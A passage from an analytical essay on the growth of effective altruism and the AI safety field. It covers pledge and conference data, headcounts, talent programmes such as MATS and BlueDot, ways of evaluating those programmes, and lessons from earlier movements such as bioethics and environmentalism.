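The fall in pledges looks worst partly because the comparison stops before the year-end giving season. A projection for the whole of 2023 put the fall at 44%, from 1,493 new pledges to 831. A later correction to the newsletter data suggests that subscriber numbers had levelled off by mid-2023.

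Other measures were harder to interpret. Visits to the homepage almost doubled in November 2022, presumably because people were reading about the fraud, so a rise in traffic can be a sign of trouble. Conference attendance depended on venues and budgets as well as interest. 80,000 Hours' figures showed no large effect.

People outside the movement hardly noticed its connection with FTX. When Rethink Priorities surveyed university students between November 2022 and February 2023, only 13 of the 233 who had come across effective altruism mentioned FTX or its founder. But 38% of community members surveyed in December 2022 said they were less likely to associate with the movement.

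It is hard to tell how much of the decline came from lost trust. Organisations cut back their outreach, there was less money, and several other controversies followed in early 2023. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also chose not to prioritise growth in 2024.

Pledges give a rough growth rate across the whole period. Members of Giving What We Can pledge at least 10% of their income for life. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022) reported more than 7,000 pledgers in March 2022, and Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025) reported that the total had reached 10,000. Membership therefore grew by at most about 11% a year, close to the lower of the two rates in the deadline model.

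### The recovery in 2025

CEA measures growth by sorting people into tiers according to the most committed thing they did with its programmes each year. Clicking a link in the newsletter puts someone in the tier for people exploring effective altruism, which grew from 47,000 to 58,000 in 2025. Attending EA Global puts them in a higher tier, which grew from 3,900 to 4,900. *CEA is growing again* also gives figures for each programme.

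| What people did | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the newsletter | 12,354 | 14,535 | 18% |
| Logged in to the forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | 1% |
| Attended an EAGx regional conference | 2,866 | 3,238 | 13% |
| Attended EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | 28% |
| Attended an EA Summit | 409 | 1,095 | 168% |

Summit attendance rose mainly because CEA held nine summits instead of three. Average attendance fell slightly, from about 136 people per summit to 122. Forum use held steady after two years of decline, which was a fairly good result given that CEA had more than halved the staff time it spent on the forum.

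These figures cover only contact with CEA. Someone who works full time on AI safety but skips the conferences might not appear, and EA Global attendees count as committed even if they never change their plans.

The tier closest to useful work contains people who took part in a CEA programme in the previous three years and, judging by their LinkedIn profiles, now hold a job that CEA considers high-impact. It grew by about 20%, from 2,250 people to 2,700. About 30% of the increase came from professionals who already had such jobs when they first encountered CEA. Most of the rest came from people moving into new jobs, but CEA does not claim that its programmes caused those moves. CEA thinks the tier mainly reflects its work in 2023 and 2024, which is further evidence of a lag.

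CEA set a lower growth target of 10–15% for 2026 to prepare for faster growth from 2027, but it did not cut back on events. EA Global's *Upcoming conferences* and a later calendar, *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, together list 12 summits between August and December 2026, more than in all of 2025.

Pledges have recovered too, but the total number of pledgers has grown more slowly than the number of new pledges. Whitfield and Giving What We Can (2026) reported in *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* that the number of new 10% pledges grew by 24% in 2025. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) put the number at about 1,100. These added about 12% to the organisation's existing total of more than 9,000 pledgers, before subtracting anyone who left. Whitfield and Giving What We Can also found that people were abandoning the pledge faster than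 earlier estimates suggested.

The growth rate in the deadline model describes the total size of the movement, so the relevant figure is 12%. Using 24% would greatly overstate the value of an extra recruit over a long horizon. The 2026 target of about 1,500 new pledges would only bring recruitment back to its 2022 level.

Even the total number of pledgers is a poor measure of how much they donate. Giving What We Can has donation data for only about 30% of them. It has weak evidence that many of the others aren't keeping the pledge, but also anecdotes about people who give without reporting it.

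### Counting the AI safety field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The author used Google searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated the number of full-time workers at each from its website.

At the fitted rate of 21% a year, the technical field doubles every 3.6 years. At 30%, the non-technical field would double every 2.6 years, but the 30% rate comes from a straight-line fit, which assumes the field adds the same number of people each year. Its percentage growth would therefore fall as it gets bigger.

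The author's previous count, 400 people in 2022, implies a faster rate. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years requires growth of about 40% a year, or a doubling every two years.

Neither figure is quite right. The 2025 analysis gives each organisation one staff number for its whole history, so it counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic from 2021, when the company began. This overstates the field's past size and leaves out hiring by existing organisations, which makes the growth rate too low. The 40% figure is probably too high. Organisations in the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 account for 386 technical workers, compared with about 300 in the earlier count. Some of the extra people joined later, but the earlier count may also have missed some organisations.

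Both counts leave out people who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley thought this made the total a significant underestimate, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. He estimated that his centre had 18 technical workers, while the list had 10. But a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of the 25 staff listed there worked on risks from transformative AI.

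A constant undercount would not affect the growth rate. But if the number of researchers outside the listed organisations is growing faster than the number inside, these figures understate the field's growth.

AI companies are growing too, so the safety field can expand and still fall behind them. The count included 90 technical safety workers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined. If the companies' research staff doubled every year while the technical safety field grew by 21% a year, the number of safety workers per company researcher would fall to less than a quarter of its current level after three years.

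### Public campaigns

Campaigns can gain supporters much faster than training programmes can train people, because signing a statement takes a few minutes. On 28 July 2026, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed it, about as many people as worked in the whole AI safety field ten months earlier.

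A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", gathered signatures almost as quickly. It appeared on 18 November 2026, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 was broader, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support.

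Small teams can run campaigns like these. The 2025 count lists only 79 people at advocacy organisations, about 7% of the field. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, was the largest with 20 people, though it began only in 2023. A staff count is a poor measure of a group like PauseAI, because volunteers do much of its work and its membership can grow without hiring.

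A signature also adds much less to the field than a recruit does. Most signatories stay in their jobs, and some sign several statements. A campaign that gains 1,000 names in one week may gain few in the next, so an annual growth rate based on that week would be meaningless. Still, if one in twenty of the AI company employees who signed in July moved into safety work, the field would gain 55 skilled people, about as many as it adds in three months at 21% a year.

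The campaigns might also change what companies and governments do. Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay twelve days after the November statement. But the training had been due to start in November, so the company may well have decided on the delay before it saw the statement. The July letter came four months before the announcement, and between the two METR reported that research at Anthropic was accelerating. Any of these could have influenced the company, and the order of events doesn't show which did.

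### Recruitment and the news

Growth can compound through new members only if existing members cause it. Effective altruism organisations recruited for both effective altruism and AI safety, so comparing the two communities in 2023 gives some idea of how much the news affects growth. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT and FTX collapsed. By August 2023, Google searches for existential risk from AI were on course to more than triple that year, while searches for effective altruism were on course to fall by about a fifth. The number of highly rated posts about AI on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, was on course to rise from 552 to about 1,100.

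Recruitment is unlikely to explain such a sudden difference. However, searching for a topic is very different from working on it, and some of the fall in interest in effective altruism was a return to normal after the publicity of 2022.

Governments also created many of the new jobs. The organisations in the 2025 count that started in 2023 or later employ 438 people, 135 of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. People in the AI safety field may have helped persuade governments to set these bodies up. If so, some of the jobs came from earlier policy work, but still not from members recruiting other members.

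Published research has moved in the same direction. One tracking project identified 9 papers on the safety of advanced AI for 2019 and 954 for 2026. Safety organisations and funders produced or funded 5 of the 2019 papers and 150 of the 2026 papers, so most of the growth has come from researchers outside the dedicated field. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the boundary with neighbouring topics is blurry, but only a very large error would change that conclusion.

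Effective altruism provides better evidence that recruitment works. Giving What We Can's partnerships and its booths at effective altruism conferences brought in about 30% of its new pledges in 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism increased attendance at EA Global partly by moving its East Coast conference to New York and sending more emails, while its overall spending rose by only 0.4% like for like.

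Growth that depends on paid promotion can stop quickly. Facebook advertising roughly tripled the number of newsletter subscribers in late 2016 and 2017, but the number who opened emails or clicked links rose only by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Growth slowed after the campaign ended.

Training programmes can also more easily enrol people who have already heard about the problem in the news, but news coverage alone can't train them. Nobody has measured how much of the AI safety field's growth came from news coverage and how much from recruitment, though the answer matters mainly to people who expect transformative AI to take a long time.

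Suppose members caused half of the 21% annual growth in technical staff. With ten years left and no lag, an extra recruit would lead to about 17 person-years of work, compared with 30 if members caused all of it. With three years left, the figures would be 3.5 and 4.0.

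## Surveys and follow-ups of recruitment programmes

Headcounts show how fast a movement has grown but not why people joined, so funders and training programmes have tried to find out by asking people what changed their careers and checking where former participants ended up. Some programmes probably change people's careers, and quite quickly, but nobody has established how many of those people would have entered the field anyway.

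### What people credit for their careers

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran two long surveys of people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Each covered a few hundred people, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations and some promising people early in their careers. The funder ran the surveys partly to evaluate its own grants.

Open Philanthropy expected the 2020 survey to take two hours and guessed that the median respondent spent about three. Claire Zabel, who led the funder's grantmaking in this area, managed the project, according to Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*. Leaders of several organisations in the survey, including the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gave feedback on its design.

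Both surveys measured influence in several ways. In one section, respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers in their own words, so they could name a partner or their own curiosity as well as a programme. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the 2023 answers from 329 people, 60% of whom named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's capacity-building team was supporting.

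| Influence | People who named it in their top four | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

Coefficient Giving found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that run recruitment programmes. Those organisations' contacts are probably more likely than most people to credit such programmes. Respondents also knew that Coefficient Giving was running the survey, which may have made them think of its grantees. The grantmaker who published the figures acknowledged both problems and said the team tried to correct for them when using the data.

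It is harder to correct for the people the survey missed, such as those who joined a university group, lost interest and left. The survey covered only people who were in the field or seemed likely to enter it, so it shows how many successful careers passed through a university group but not how often a group leads to a successful career. The 82 people who named a group would be 8% of those reached if the groups had reached 1,000 people, but only 0.4% if they had reached 20,000.

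The results are also getting old, since they mostly capture effects from 2020 to 2022. MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22, so only a few respondents could have named it, and its 2% doesn't indicate its influence now.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* gives a rough check from outside the funder. It asked members of the effective altruism community what had most increased their ability to have a positive impact, and 38.7% chose personal contacts, 37.1% the 80,000 Hours website and 25.6% effective altruism groups. The questions and respondents were different, so the near match on groups may be a coincidence, but the evidence that groups matter doesn't come only from a funder asking about its own grants. This survey also missed people who had left the community.

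Even an honest list of influences doesn't show which of them a career depended on. The grantmaker also collected career stories, and said that it chose people whose work seemed impactful. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research thought that a community like Harvard's student AI safety group had probably been necessary for taking the field seriously as a career. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thought that knowing people in Oxford who were already interested in AI safety might have led to the same step about six months sooner. Both could name a university group among their top four influences, even though it may have made the difference to a whole career for one of them and only to about six months for the other.

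### Where MATS alumni went

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were in alignment jobs or internships, 29% were doing independent alignment research and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. The response rate was 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in all. In total, 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, but the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were.

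The 1.4% figure represents one person. MATS originally reported 7%, then removed two people who hadn't completed the programme by the cutoff and two who had replied late. Counting the late replies would raise the figure to 4.1%.

In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone from MATS later said that its longer-running career data showed eight alumni employed in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. The 2024 survey implies a higher ratio, about 35 to 1, for people in jobs or internships. Alumni who had moved to capabilities may have been less willing to fill in the survey, or later cohorts may have made different choices. At 8 to 1, about 11% of the alumni in either kind of role work on capabilities, which matters more if their work speeds up AI development.

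MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. In *Where do MATS alumni go?*, MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer, and treated the results as an upper bound on its impact. The analysis is inconsistent about the share working at AI safety organisations, which is 50–80% or more in the text but 83–100% for every cohort in the table.

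The publication figures are more useful. Of the 33 respondents from the two most recent groups, 12 had published something since MATS, compared with 56 of 73 from earlier groups. Part of the difference is probably because research takes time to produce and publish.

Respondents most often said MATS had helped them by improving their research or technical skills (32 people), strengthening their CV (30), giving them professional connections (24) and providing a reference from a mentor (21). Better skills let someone do work they couldn't have done before. A stronger CV or a reference may mostly help them beat another applicant, though it also saves employers some of the effort of finding good candidates.

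Many fellows were already heading for the field. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort what they might have done without the programme, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said independent alignment research with a mentor, and 21% said work at a technology company on something other than alignment. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without help, so a high placement rate may reflect good selection more than good training.

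Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't need to be the only reason anyone gets hired. This defence is stronger when timelines are short. Getting someone into useful work six months early adds half a person-year whether transformative AI arrives in three years or ten, whereas recruiting someone who would not otherwise have joined the field adds much less if transformative AI arrives in three.

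Half a person-year is also roughly what it takes to add a MATS fellow, so the fellowship would break even without recruiting anyone new if fellows gained six months on average. There is little evidence for a gain that large. Only 10% of alumni in the 2024 survey said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. However, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. Some benefits were also much larger than a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, said it would not exist without MATS.

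### An online course and a bootcamp

BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows everyone admitted to one early course, which avoids some of the problems of relying on volunteer respondents. BlueDot offered places to 342 of 450 applicants and judged from their applications that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. Two years later, it searched online for all 342, sent out a survey and concluded that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full time.

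Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already wanted to work in the field when they applied. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plans. BlueDot compared participants' plans with what they did next and with their survey answers, and concluded that most of the 20 would not have been in AI safety without the course. The number working in the field rose almost sevenfold, but BlueDot credited the course with changing the career direction of only about 6% of the people admitted.

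Even 6% could be too high. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two measurements, and some people with no interest in AI safety careers in January 2022 would probably have become interested by January 2024 without taking a course. On the other hand, some of the 85 might have moved into other work if the course hadn't shown them how to enter the field.

BlueDot's courses have changed a lot since then, and its current evidence is weaker. BlueDot Impact now advertises more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters found no published definition of an impactful role, and no published method for the 25% figure or number of graduates it was based on. If the rate applied to all 10,000 alumni, 2,500 people would have landed such roles, more than twice the estimated size of the AI safety field in September 2025. The figure may cover only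 recent graduates, or include many jobs outside AI safety.

ARENA is a five-week bootcamp in London that teaches machine learning skills for safety research. Its sixth programme, in September and October 2025, had 27 participants from about 280 applications. On a ten-point scale, their average confidence rose from 3.7 to 6.1 in interpretability (the study of AI models' internal workings) and from 4.2 to 7.0 in evaluating language models. They estimated that learning the material on their own would have taken about eleven weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching.

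On the last day of ARENA, four participants had firm offers to start or continue full-time technical safety work within four months, and 23 were applying for such jobs or planning to. These results are encouraging, but most participants had not yet had time to find a job. Participants' average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career had risen only from 7.7 to 8.4 out of ten, because most had arrived fairly sure.

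### What a career change costs

The BlueDot course cost about £440 a student, or £150,000 in total. If it changed 20 careers, each cost about £7,500. If "most of the 20" means 15, the figure is £10,000. Dividing the total by all 105 additional people gives about £1,400, but that counts people who had already planned to enter the field.

Estimates of AI Safety Camp's effect depend even more on the method used. Holton and Yagudin traced the careers of 101 past participants and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety only after the camp. Excluding those with earlier research experience in related areas left eight (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal. Only about a tenth of all participants replied, and the share falls to 1.6% if the camp was pivotal for none of the others.

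Holton and Yagudin settled on 5–10%, which gave their estimates of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. At 1.6%, the same budgets would give about $38,000 to $190,000. The camp deserves credit for commissioning and publishing an assessment that included the unflattering 1.6% figure, although the directors of the firm that produced it were camp alumni.

| Programme | Cost per participant | Share whose career changed | Cost per career change |
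|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 course | £440 | 6% | £7,500 |
| AI Safety Camp | $600–3,000 | 5–10% | $6,000–60,000 |
| MATS | $40,800 for each extra fellow | Unknown; 25% assumed | $163,000 |
| MATS | $40,800 for each extra fellow | Unknown; 50% assumed | $82,000 |

The programmes in the table take people at different stages, so it shouldn't be read as a ranking. MATS takes people who are close to professional research, while an online course may be a participant's first serious contact with the subject. If a funder closed the expensive programmes and kept the cheap ones, fewer course graduates might get jobs.

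The programmes also share many of their successes. Kidd took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, helped run a university effective altruism group, attended a workshop in Berkeley and was a fellow at MATS before leading it. Each of these programmes could reasonably count Kidd's career change as a success. If four programmes each report spending $20,000 on the same person, that career change cost $80,000. Adding up the programmes' reported successes would count it four times and make the whole system look cheaper than it is.

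### When a placement adds nobody

A programme can change someone's career without enlarging the field, if that person takes a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* imagined 300–500 people applying for each post. Many capable applicants would then miss out, and some would eventually give up and work elsewhere.

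Weronika Żurek's review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, found that the field has many young technical researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. Żurek expected 2,000–2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. At the growth rates estimated in 2025, the field adds about 280 full-time workers a year, or roughly one for every seven to nine graduates. The true number of graduates per added worker is probably lower, since the 2025 count missed many people and some graduates attend more than one fellowship. Even so, a junior researcher's placement is weak evidence that the field has gained a researcher.

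Displacement is less of a worry when a graduate starts an organisation, because that creates jobs. It also matters less for roles that employers struggle to fill. Measuring it would require asking employers whom they would have hired instead. Thomas-Walters found that only 80,000 Hours had come close to doing this, by reporting 15 placements in which an employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

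### How long recruits take

The Coefficient Giving grantmaker claims, from experience with grantees, that many people do useful work within a year of getting involved, and the follow-ups give this some support. MATS found that 61% of the scholars in its spring 2024 extension were working full time on AI safety within five months, and another 22% were doing some related work. But these were 36 people who had continued their research after the main programme, so they were probably among the most committed. At ARENA, the participants with firm offers would be working within eight months of applications opening.

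These figures leave out the time people spent preparing to apply. Someone gave Hobbhahn a book about the dangers of superintelligence in the first week of university in 2015. Hobbhahn studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, started research on the side in 2022 and joined MATS in early 2023. The lag was about seven years from first contact, though only a few months at most from the fellowship. But few people expected transformative AI soon in 2015, and students who did might have taken less time.

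A first job can also come well before useful work. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, spent a year after university on three AI safety internships. Nanda described the first as "kind of useless impact wise" and the second as not particularly impactful, though it taught real skills. Kidd says the most important results of MATS, such as new organisations and field-defining research, typically appear 6–18 months after the programme. Training can also continue after a fellowship. Of 647 alumni in a database covering nine fellowships, 72 had gone on to another one.

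School pupils usually take longest to start doing useful work, and the grantmaker accepted that short timelines weaken the case for programmes aimed at them. Nanda discovered the field through online fiction at 14 and went to a summer camp at 17 or 18, but didn't start the internships until after a three-year degree. However, one commenter said some high-school students do useful work within a year.

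Undergraduates vary more in how long they take to become useful. Max Nadeau went to a workshop while at Harvard and was offered a teaching role at a machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. That role led to an internship at Redwood Research. A student who does a PhD first could need five years or more, but doesn't have to finish it to be useful. A discussion of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* treats a PhD as about five years of research in which the student becomes steadily more productive.

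Mid-career professionals should move into safety work fastest when they already have the skills, and more slowly when they have to retrain or give up a senior job. None of these follow-ups reports separately how long they took. Six of ARENA's 27 participants had worked as software engineers for more than a year, but ARENA doesn't report whether they found safety jobs sooner than the students did.

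The lags in the table are rough judgements based on these cases. Each date is the latest a person could start and still do one year of useful work before transformative AI arrives. One year of work would roughly repay the cost of an extra MATS fellow if half of such fellows would not otherwise have joined the field.

| Audience | Assumed lag | Start by, if AI arrives in January 2028 | January 2030 | January 2038 |
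|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-career professionals with relevant skills | 6 months | July 2026 | July 2028 | July 2036 |
| Graduates ready for a research fellowship | 1 year | January 2026 | January 2028 | January 2036 |
| Undergraduates new to the field | 2 years | January 2025 | January 2027 | January 2035 |
| School pupils who finish a degree first | 5 years | January 2022 | January 2024 | January 2032 |

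As of December 2026, every date in the January 2028 column has passed, though an experienced professional could start as late as January 2027 if six months of work were enough. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the window for undergraduates is about to close if they need two years, but stays open for another year if they need only one. Organisers would therefore benefit a lot from knowing which estimate is more accurate, particularly now that AI tools may be helping beginners do more.

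The dates apply to programmes that already exist, and a new one would have to begin earlier.

### What a comparison group would add

No programme in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a comparison group, but the organisers of a regional effective altruism conference in Australia attempted one. In *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* (2024), Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed attendees before the September 2023 conference and again six months later, and asked the same questions of people who knew about effective altruism but hadn't attended.

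The 78 people who completed both surveys answered 20 numerical questions on topics such as volunteering, job applications and how many friends they had in the community. Only the change in donations differed significantly between attendees and non-attendees. Donations fell by A$1,263 among non-attendees and barely changed among attendees. Fodor and Tidmarsh thought this difference was probably spurious, because some people give once a year and the second survey missed their usual month.

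At the start, attendees had an average of 12.9 friends in the community, compared with 4.9 for the other group, and were probably younger. According to a comment on the study, it had only a 23% chance of detecting the small effects in question, and a reliable test would need about 200 people in each group. If a conference transforms the careers of one attendee in ten, the study would have included only about four such people. So the study is decent evidence against large changes in the typical attendee, but it could easily have missed valuable changes in a few.

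A programme could choose twice as many suitable applicants as it has places, admit half of them by lottery and compare the two groups' careers a year or two later. Random selection would make the groups equally motivated and equally exposed to news about AI, on average, so any large difference in their later work would probably come from the programme. Applicants who lose the lottery could instead join a waiting list for the next cohort. This is fairer, but it limits the comparison to the months before they start, so it would suit a short online course better than a fellowship whose main results take more than a year.

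A trial would need a large but achievable number of participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share working on AI safety, it would need about 100 people in each group. A recent MATS cohort had about 120 fellows. Detecting a rise from 30% to 36%, about the size of the effect that BlueDot claimed for its 2022 course, would take nearly 1,000 people in each group. BlueDot could manage that, but a bootcamp of 27 people would have to pool its data with others.

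Kidd opposes a lottery at MATS. Its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and Kidd fears that slightly weaker fellows would waste the time of these mentors, who are the hardest people in the field to replace. The results would also take 6–18 months, and MATS expects only a few years before artificial general intelligence. A lottery confined to applicants whom mentors rate about equally would partly answer the first objection, but the results would take just as long.

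Thomas-Walters's own proposal avoids the delay by using past applicants. Most programmes score their applications, and someone just below the cutoff is probably about as able as someone just above it. Researchers could use a regression discontinuity design, looking up both groups on LinkedIn and comparing what share of each works in AI safety 18 months after the decision. If the share jumps at the cutoff, the programme is probably the cause.

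Comparing accepted and rejected applicants near the cutoff would be harder at MATS than it sounds. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants to the summer 2026 programme had applied before, so some rejected applicants will later have become fellows. Others will have joined a different fellowship. The comparison would then measure what MATS adds beyond the alternatives, which is arguably what a funder needs to know, but a small difference wouldn't show that fellowships in general are useless. There may also be too few people near the cutoff. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* reports that MATS had 446 alumni by early 2026, and only a fraction of them will have been borderline cases.

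Someone who has worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, raised a more basic objection. In their experience, the best three participants out of fifteen often have more impact than the other twelve combined, and a comparison at the cutoff doesn't measure the programme's effect on those three. When another commenter raised a similar concern, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme. Both points are plausible, and a cutoff study can't be used to tell which is right. It would be more useful for deciding whether to expand a programme from 60 places to 70 than whether to run it at all.

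Some of this evidence may already exist. Kidd said Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had not published them. ML4Good published its own assessment after the audit appeared and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, while the Australian study took about A$4,000 and 100 hours of work. Even if transformative AI is three years away, a study of past applicants could produce results in time to influence most of the remaining cohorts.

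## What earlier movements show about fast growth

Older movements offer some evidence on whether a movement that grows quickly ends up better off than one that grows slowly, because historians know how they turned out. Surveys of recent recruits can't show this. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for young fields that resembled AI safety as it stood in mid-2016 and traced how each had developed. The table gives the time from each field's beginnings to clear influence.

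| Field | Beginnings | Sign of influence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryonics | 1960s | Only about 250 people preserved by 2015 | None after 50 years |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Mid-1980s | Little funding or scientific attention by 2017 | None after 30 years |
| Law and economics | 1940s | Part of mainstream legal scholarship by the 1980s | About 40 years |
| Bioethics | Late 1960s | 84% of US medical schools required an ethics course by 1984 | About 15 years |
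| US environmentalism | Early 1960s | Major federal laws and a new agency by 1970 | Under 10 years |

Muehlhauser studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields quickly, and warned that the quicker accounts were more likely to contain mistakes.

### Publicity before results

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building almost anything atom by atom, which Eric Drexler began promoting in the 1980s. Advocates of both wrote for the general public and attracted wide media coverage before they had done much technical work. They also dismissed the established sciences closest to their own, cryobiology and chemistry. Many scientists in those fields resented the attention, and some wrongly assumed it had brought in a lot of money.

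According to one cryonicist's history, cryobiologists changed the bylaws of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out and urged California's funeral regulator to shut them down. They also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. Similarly, the national nanotechnology programme that the US government was backing by 2003 largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

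In Cotton-Barratt's growth model, a controversial campaign permanently put off 1% of potential members. Cryonics and nanotechnology may have done worse, because they put off the scientists they most needed to recruit. But Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether the scientists' hostility made much difference. The central claims of both fields may be wrong, which would explain their slow growth and much of the hostility.

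AI safety is in a better position because many AI researchers already take its concerns seriously. Public campaigns against AI companies could still alienate some of the people whose help the field needs.

### Forty years of training lawyers and judges

The American conservative legal movement took the opposite approach. Muehlhauser's account relies mainly on a 2008 history by the political scientist Steven Teles. The movement's first success was law and economics, a field that uses economic analysis to study legal rules and began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s.

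Much of the law and economics movement's later growth came from one organiser, Henry Manne, who ran several-week seminars teaching economics to law professors. He also set up a training programme for federal judges and fellowships for economists who wanted law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 went on to academic jobs, mostly in law schools. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of the seminars.

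Between 1985 and 1989, the Olin Foundation and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million (over $9 million in 2017 dollars) to law and economics. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave more than 15 times as much in 2025 alone. Funders can pay for more seminars, but they can't do much to speed up the careers of the people who attend.

The rest of the movement began badly. The first conservative public-interest law firms each covered a region and depended on local businesses, which often dropped their free-market principles when state intervention suited them. In 1980, Michael Horowitz wrote a report for one of the movement's funders, criticising nearly everything the movement was doing. Soon afterwards, students founded the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Foundations gradually moved their money to organisations that followed Horowitz's advice.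 Two of the most successful new firms opened in 1989 and 1991 and later won important Supreme Court cases.

The movement therefore took about a decade to act on a correct diagnosis of its mistakes. Teles concluded that politics offers great opportunities to people "willing to wait for effects that may not emerge for decades". A movement that expects transformative AI in three years can't wait that long, but it could commission a report as frank as Horowitz's and act on it faster.

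Individual scholars became productive much sooner than the movement became influential. Douglas Baird, a law professor at Chicago, recalled that someone could study an unfamiliar area of law for six weeks and then write articles that overturned it. A major journal accepted one of Baird's articles four days after he had the idea. AI safety recruits may also do good research within months, but the lag in the earlier models covers only the time until a recruit's first useful work. If the work has to persuade judges, officials or company executives before it matters, the full delay could be much longer.

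### When the outside world is ready

Bioethics shows that a small group of experts can gain a large influence within about a decade. Funders spent roughly $10–20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Hastings Center, its first major institute, opened in 1969. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics followed in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. One of the Kennedy Institute's early recruits was the main author of the Belmont Report of 1978, one of the field's most influential documents.

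In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required students to take an ethics course. Twelve years later, 84% did. Hospitals changed even faster. In 1983, only about 4% of larger hospitals had an ethics committee, but a presidential commission had encouraged others to set them up and published a model law. By 1985, 60% of hospitals had a committee.

Bioethicists succeeded partly because American doctors had left medical ethics to them. New treatments and research scandals created demand for ethical advice, and the American Medical Association took little interest in providing it. In Europe, medical organisations kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists had much less influence. The American field could hardly have grown fast enough to meet the demand if it had started training people only when courts and commissions asked for help.

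Neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government, benefited from a similar opening after a longer wait. Twenty-six thinkers met in 1938 to revive economic liberalism, and their successors spent the next three decades developing ideas and training supporters. When high inflation and unemployment discredited the dominant Keynesian economics in the 1970s, they had an alternative ready. Muehlhauser thinks they may have succeeded mainly because big business supported them, so a movement without rich allies can't assume that decades of preparation would bring the same results.

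Environmentalism grew faster because much of the public became concerned at the same time. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who chose air and water pollution as a problem deserving more government attention rose from 17% to 53%. The first Earth Day, in April 1970, reportedly drew 20 million people, though Muehlhauser couldn't find an original source for the figure.

Yet the movement had only two full-time lobbyists in 1969, the year Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act. The main environmental organisations had almost nothing to do with the act, which required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. The organisations realised only later that they could sue agencies that failed to do this properly, and such lawsuits became one of their most important tools. The movement needed skilled people to use the opportunity that public concern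 had produced.

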